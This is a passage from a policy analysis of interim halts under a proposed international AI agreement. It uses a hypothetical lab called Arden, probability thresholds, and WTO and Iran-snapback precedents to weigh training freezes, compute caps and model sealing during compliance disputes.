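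If work stops during the dispute, each month of argument costs Arden c and brings it no training. Arden may still object with a poor case. Suppose it has a 3% chance of clearing itself, and winning would let it do a year of work worth $24 billion. The objection is then worth $720 million, more than the $600 million that a three-month dispute costs. An interim halt therefore removes the reason to prolong weak objections, but it doesn't prevent them.

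Stopping work during the dispute also gives Arden's rivals a reason to stall. A rival that gains r from each month Arden is idle, and pays k to keep the dispute going, will keep asking for expert reviews as long as r > k. The agreement mainly needs deadlines for the accusers and the technical body if work stops, and for the state under review if work continues.

The size of these gains depends on who is ahead. Finke assumes that American models will stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Arden had that lead and its rivals kept advancing at the same pace, a 90-day interim halt would cut the lead to about four months, and a seven-month halt would erase it. If the rivals also had to stop at the threshold, Arden could lose no more than its lead. If they didn't, a dispute as long as Iran's 684 days would leave Arden more than 15 months behind. A leader under an interim halt therefore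 wants a quick ruling, while every state behind it gains from delay.

A trailing state would normally reach the threshold after the leader, which should have stopped by then. If the leader has stopped and the interim rule lets work continue, the trailing state could take the lead by stalling for a few months. It might value taking the lead more than a leader values slightly extending one, so it would probably try harder to stall. If the interim rule required a halt, the trailing state would lose little, since the leader would have stopped too. But if the leader had vetoed its own finding or never joined the agreement, the trailing state would fall further behind each month it halted and would have a strong reason to withdraw.

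### How sure the council must be

The council has to choose between stopping and continuing before it knows whether the finding is right. Let p be the probability that Arden's model really crossed the threshold, W the cost of a wrongful halt, and H the cost of letting a real crossing continue during the dispute. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)W and continuing has an expected cost of pH. Stopping is cheaper if

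p > W / (W + H).

With illustrative values of 1 for W and 20 for H, the line is 1/21, or about 5%. It rises to 17% if H is 5 and falls to 1% if H is 100.

If the council treats all levels of ability as equally likely before Arden's test of 100 projects, a score of 57 means a probability of about 92% that the model's true level is above 50. A score of 42 means a probability of just over 5%, so under a 5% line the council would stop the work even though the model scored eight points below the threshold. In practice, the line would act as a second, lower threshold. If drafters had already set the first one low to allow for measurement error, they would be counting the same error twice.

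H is also easy to overstate. It is the harm a catastrophe would do, multiplied by the chance that continuing work during the dispute causes one. A model could cross the threshold and do no harm for months, particularly if the agreement has a generous safety margin. In a long dispute, however, the lab gets closer to the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. H may then grow faster than W, which would justify a lower line for long disputes than for short ones.

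#### Who sets the values

Scientists can estimate p, but they can't measure W and H in the same way, because both losses depend on how much a government fears advanced AI and how much it expects to gain from it. Arden and its customers would bear most of the loss from a wrongful halt, while the whole world might bear the loss from a missed crossing. Arden would therefore argue for a high W, and a rival that profits when Arden stops work would give W almost no weight.

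Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *How to pace the US frontier*, their proposal for American regulation. One of their options is for independent assessors to enforce a cap on risk, for example less than 1% existential risk per month. They think this could be the best regime if governments ran it well, but warn that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves more room for government malice or incompetence. Finke notes that governments may be more or less cautious than an expert council, and may see its judgment as a limit on their sovereignty.

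It would be sensible for the technical body to estimate p and for the member states to fix the ratio of H to W in the treaty before anyone is under review. Governments would then negotiate without knowing for certain which country the first case would concern. The leading states could guess, and would probably push for a ratio that protected their labs, but this is still better than having the council vote on the ratio after it knows which country will have to stop.

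#### False accusations

A low line is easy to exploit. Suppose the council starts with a 1% probability that Arden crossed the threshold, and a rival's intelligence service produces a report that would be five times as likely if Arden had crossed it as if it hadn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to 4.8%, just enough for an interim halt. Without proving anything, the rival could keep the lab idle for a year by producing a new report each month, each leading to another 30-day halt.

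The calculation also assumes that the rival reports honestly. If it would accuse Arden whether or not Arden was guilty, the accusation is not evidence and p should stay at 1%. A council could therefore base p only on evidence that the technical body had gathered or checked. This would be slower, and it would give a guilty state another reason to refuse access, unless refusal led to a halt.

Drafters could also deter accusations by making the accuser risk a loss. American courts normally require someone who asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops conduct before trial, to post a bond that compensates the other side if the order proves wrong. Drafters could require a similar bond from a country that accuses Arden, and the bond would have to exceed what the accuser gains from the halt. Or they could require the accuser's own labs to stop the same kind of work for as long as Arden's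 do. That would remove most of a direct rival's gain, but it wouldn't deter a country without a frontier lab, and third countries could still overtake both.

### Trade rulings that take effect by default

Every voting rule also determines what happens while members disagree. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade from 1948 to 1994, a panel of experts ruled on each dispute, but the ruling had no legal force until the members adopted it by consensus. The losing government could keep the disputed measure by withholding its consent. Most losing governments eventually let rulings through, but they were least likely to do so when a lot was at stake. The European Community blocked two rulings against its banana import rules, in 1993 and 1994.

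The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT system in 1995, reversed the default, so its members adopt a ruling unless all of them object, including the government that won. The banana dispute then got a prompt decision under the new system, but the Europeans were slow to comply. The WTO adopted a ruling against their rules in September 1997, and they couldn't block it. They changed the rules, but not enough, and in 1999 the United States won permission to impose $191.4 million a year in trade penalties. The parties settled only in December 2009, more than twelve years after the ruling.

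The steel dispute went better, but the disputed tariffs stayed in force during the case. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003, and Bush lifted them the next month, with the European Union ready to retaliate. By then the US steel industry had already had 20 months of protection, because WTO members may keep a disputed measure during the case and normally owe no compensation for the past. The same rule would be much more dangerous for AI because a model trained during a dispute, unlike a tariff that has been lifted, still exists after the ruling unless the agreement orders its destruction and inspectors can find every copy.

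#### Appealing into the void

A government can hold up the automatic adoption of a panel's ruling by appealing, because the members can't adopt the ruling until the appeal is over. The members appoint the seven appeals judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States kept blocking appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. An appeal now suspends a ruling indefinitely. According to the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*, governments had appealed 32 rulings "into the void" by April 2025.

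On January 30, 2026, a panel upheld a Chinese complaint against tax credits in the American Inflation Reduction Act. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth 2026) reports that the United States appealed on February 24. That same day, it blocked for the 95th time a proposal from 130 countries to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body. *Into the Void* (Naidu 2026) treats the case as evidence that countries demanding new rules on other countries' subsidies can run prohibited subsidies of their own without serious consequences. The European Union and Indonesia also took advantage of the vacancies in November 2025, when both appealed a ruling on steel duties.

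Some American complaints about the appeals body were well founded. A report by Japan's economy ministry, METI, lists several, including missed 90-day deadlines, judges who kept working on cases after their terms had expired, and opinions on issues the judges didn't need to settle. But blocking appointments went beyond fixing these faults, because it gave every losing government a way to suspend a ruling.

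The EU and several other members set up a substitute in which they agree to take appeals to arbitrators. The first case it decided, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, was a dispute between the EU and Colombia over duties on frozen fries. A government that prefers to leave appeals unheard can stay out, as the United States has. The EU has asked Indonesia to join, without success. In June 2026 Third World Network reported little or no progress toward reviving the original body.

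If a halt agreement let Arden both appeal a finding and block the appointment of the appeal judges, it could recreate the GATT veto. Drafters could prevent this by keeping the interim halt in force during an appeal, making the finding final if nobody has decided the appeal within, say, 90 days, and letting judges serve until their successors arrive. They could still tolerate a short delay, as the WTO does. In February 2026 China blocked the EU's first request for a panel on Chinese patent licensing, but WTO rules allow an accused government only one such postponement because a second request succeeds automatically.

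### Sanctions that no veto could stop

UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 under a procedure that restored them unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The Council created this procedure, known as snapback, in 2015, when it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and lifted its earlier sanctions. *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) explains how it worked. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return automatically after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution keeping them lifted. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to.

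Russia could ordinarily have vetoed a resolution to restore the sanctions. Under snapback, the Council instead considered a resolution to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19, a resolution to continue the relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension. United Nations records show that it failed by nine votes to four. Because both proposals lacked the votes to pass, no permanent member had to use its veto to bring the sanctions back. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have been in force again since September 27.

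#### The legal dispute

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the sanctions never returned, and *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out their arguments. Under the nuclear deal, a complaint was to go to a joint commission, then to the foreign ministers and then to an advisory board, with 15 days for each. The three European governments had begun this process in 2020, but the commission never met and the later steps never took place. These governments had earlier criticized Iran for skipping the same steps when it reduced its own commitments. Iran also accused the Europeans of bad faith, and its allies argued that they had lost the right to complain by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits.

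The Europeans reply that Resolution 2231, which contains the 30-day rule, requires only a notification. The argument about the skipped steps has some force, because the resolution includes the text of the deal as an annex. A careful drafter would have said whether a complaint was valid without the earlier steps. Under a halt agreement with the same omission, Arden would surely claim that the testers had missed some preliminary stage, so the interim halt was void.

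#### How far governments obeyed

The EU and Britain restored their own sanctions alongside those of the UN, as Covington (2025) reported. Some other governments evidently took the UN measures seriously too, since they asked for exemptions from the asset freeze instead of ignoring it. The Security Council's sanctions committee received 13 such requests between September 2025 and June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026).

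Russia and China wrote back each time that they did not recognize the committee. The committee decides by consensus, so they could also stop it from updating the sanctions list, appointing eight proposed experts or approving its own report. It held no meetings in those months. The dispute also affected other work. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August 2026 the Council had still not agreed on who would lead its committees that year.

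In June, Liberia suggested that the Secretariat supply temporary reports instead, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Three months later, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate, though 11 members had voted for it (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The mandate was due to expire on September 26, 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, so the restored panel lost its legal basis before it had any members.

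It is harder to establish whether anyone has broken the restored sanctions, partly because nobody independent is monitoring them. VOA's *It's Time to Hold Iran Accountable at the UN*, an editorial presenting the American government's position, alleges that Russia bought short-range missiles from Iran and sent it attack helicopters in January 2026. European intelligence sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that ships had brought 2,000 tons of a missile-fuel ingredient from China to Iran since September 29, 2025. But the ingredient appears to fall outside the UN ban, according to Iran International's *Iran steps up imports of missile fuel precursor from China* (2025). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission estimates that China also buys about 90% of Iran's exported oil, but The New Arab notes that the UN sanctions do not directly prohibit energy trade.

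Iran has not yielded and still bars inspectors from the bombed sites, though the war makes it impossible to say how it would have responded to the sanctions alone.

The 30-day rule is worth copying in a halt agreement only with changes. It made the sanctions return by default, but not the committee and experts who were supposed to monitor them. An interim halt would need inspectors whose mandate and budget continued automatically for as long as the halt did. Snapback also let one government act on its own belief, without a finding by the IAEA or anyone else. If one rival's notice were enough to stop Arden's lab, and the council then needed consensus to let it restart, the rival could impose an indefinite halt alone. The countdown should therefore start with a report from the technical body rather than a government's notice.

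Snapback also doesn't show that great powers would accept such a rule for themselves. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, complained in 2015 that it set a precedent for getting around the American veto. Sievers and Daws answered that all five permanent members had to consent to it, and would have to consent to any similar arrangement. But in 2015 the five were agreeing to a rule about sanctions on Iran, not on themselves.

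### Stopping only part of the work

An interim halt need not close the whole lab. The disputed work could stop in three narrower ways, which drafters could also combine.

| Measure | What Arden's lab could still do | What inspectors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze further training | Sell its existing models | That the chips serve customers | Small experiments are hard to detect |
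| Cap computing power | Train and experiment up to the cap | Numbers of chips and hours of use | Better algorithms do more with the same chips |
| Seal the disputed model | Train other models and sell older ones | That the sealed file is the model they tested | Hidden copies |

The best starting point is probably to freeze further training during the dispute while existing services keep running. Lifland and colleagues propose a temporary pause of this kind for American companies, covering models used only in-house as well as those on sale. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for external inference (running models for customers). The inference has to be external because a lab could otherwise use its best model for AI research and describe that as ordinary use. Auditors would have to confirm that the models' answers went to customers.

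AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside lab and data center staff, questioned them and examined the hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible for a large run at a declared site, but less so for a few dozen chips elsewhere. The claim also depends on Arden having let the inspectors in. For Arden, the freeze would preserve current revenue but delay the next model.

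A compute cap is easier to negotiate because the parties can adjust it, but a longer dispute requires a lower cap. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as a longer-term measure, that companies devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and outputs they would publish. This leaves 5% for everything else. If Arden had 10,000 H100s, 5% would be 500 chips, enough to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about 23 days. Keeping the lab below that limit for 90 days would require a cap of at most about 130 chips.

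Sealing the disputed model would be the least disruptive measure if Arden hadn't released it, and perhaps the most disruptive if hospitals and companies already depended on it. Unlike the other measures, it preserves the evidence. If the technical body holds an encrypted copy, with keys that only it and Arden together can use, nobody can swap the model for a weaker version before a re-test. A digital fingerprint can prove that the sealed file is the right one, but not that no other copies exist. The lab could also continue its research with the previous model, which might be almost as good.

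Lifland and colleagues have a stricter alternative, which would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. At METR's doubling time of about 130 days, a nine-month-old model would have a time horizon roughly a quarter as long as the newest one's. Auditors would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which could be difficult in a company where models write most of the code.

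#### Matching the measure to the evidence

The probability rule can also determine whether a partial freeze or a full stop is better. Suppose Arden loses a quarter as much from a freeze as from a full wrongful halt, 0.25 instead of 1, and a freeze prevents 16 of the 20 units of harm from a real crossing. A freeze is better than letting everything continue if p is above 0.25/(0.25 + 16), or about 1.5%. A full stop adds 0.75 to Arden's loss and prevents the remaining 4 units of harm, so it is better than a freeze only if p is above 0.75/(0.75 + 4), or about 16%.

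If the council again treated all levels of ability as equally likely beforehand, scores from 40 to 44 on Arden's test would lead to a freeze and scores of 45 or more to a full stop. The figures are invented, but they suggest that having the option of a partial freeze should make a council slower to order a full stop. The single 5% line was low because the council could only stop everything or nothing. Partial measures also give rivals less reason to make false accusations, since they gain less if the accused lab can keep serving customers.

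### Would states join?

A leading state could object that it would never let foreigners shut down its most valuable industry before a breach was proved. Finke's analysis supports this objection. Governments may change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than about most subjects, so they will want a way out, and they are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. The WTO's experience suggests that a state may also accept an automatic rule and disable it later. The United States joined in 1995, when appeals were supposed to protect losing governments from bad rulings, and later used the appointments process to escape rulings altogether.

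But if the work continues, the threshold must be lower, because the safety margin has to cover the whole dispute. In the earlier example of preventing a 160-hour time horizon, the threshold was 113 hours for a 65-day procedure and 4.2 hours for a delay as long as Iran's. If all work stopped once the testers had reported, the margin would need to cover only 14 days of testing and 7 days of shutdown. The threshold could then be about 143 hours however long the dispute lasted, before any allowance for errors in the test.

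A leading state would thus have to choose between a low threshold that it would cross soon and a higher one with an interim halt. It might well prefer the second, especially if the halt began as a training freeze, rested on a report by the technical body and expired unless the body renewed it with new evidence. The emergency changes in the draft by Scher and colleagues similarly lapse after 30 days. Compensation for a wrongful halt would also make the interim halt more acceptable. A state that rejected both options would be asking for an agreement that let it keep training above the threshold for as long as it could prolong the dispute.
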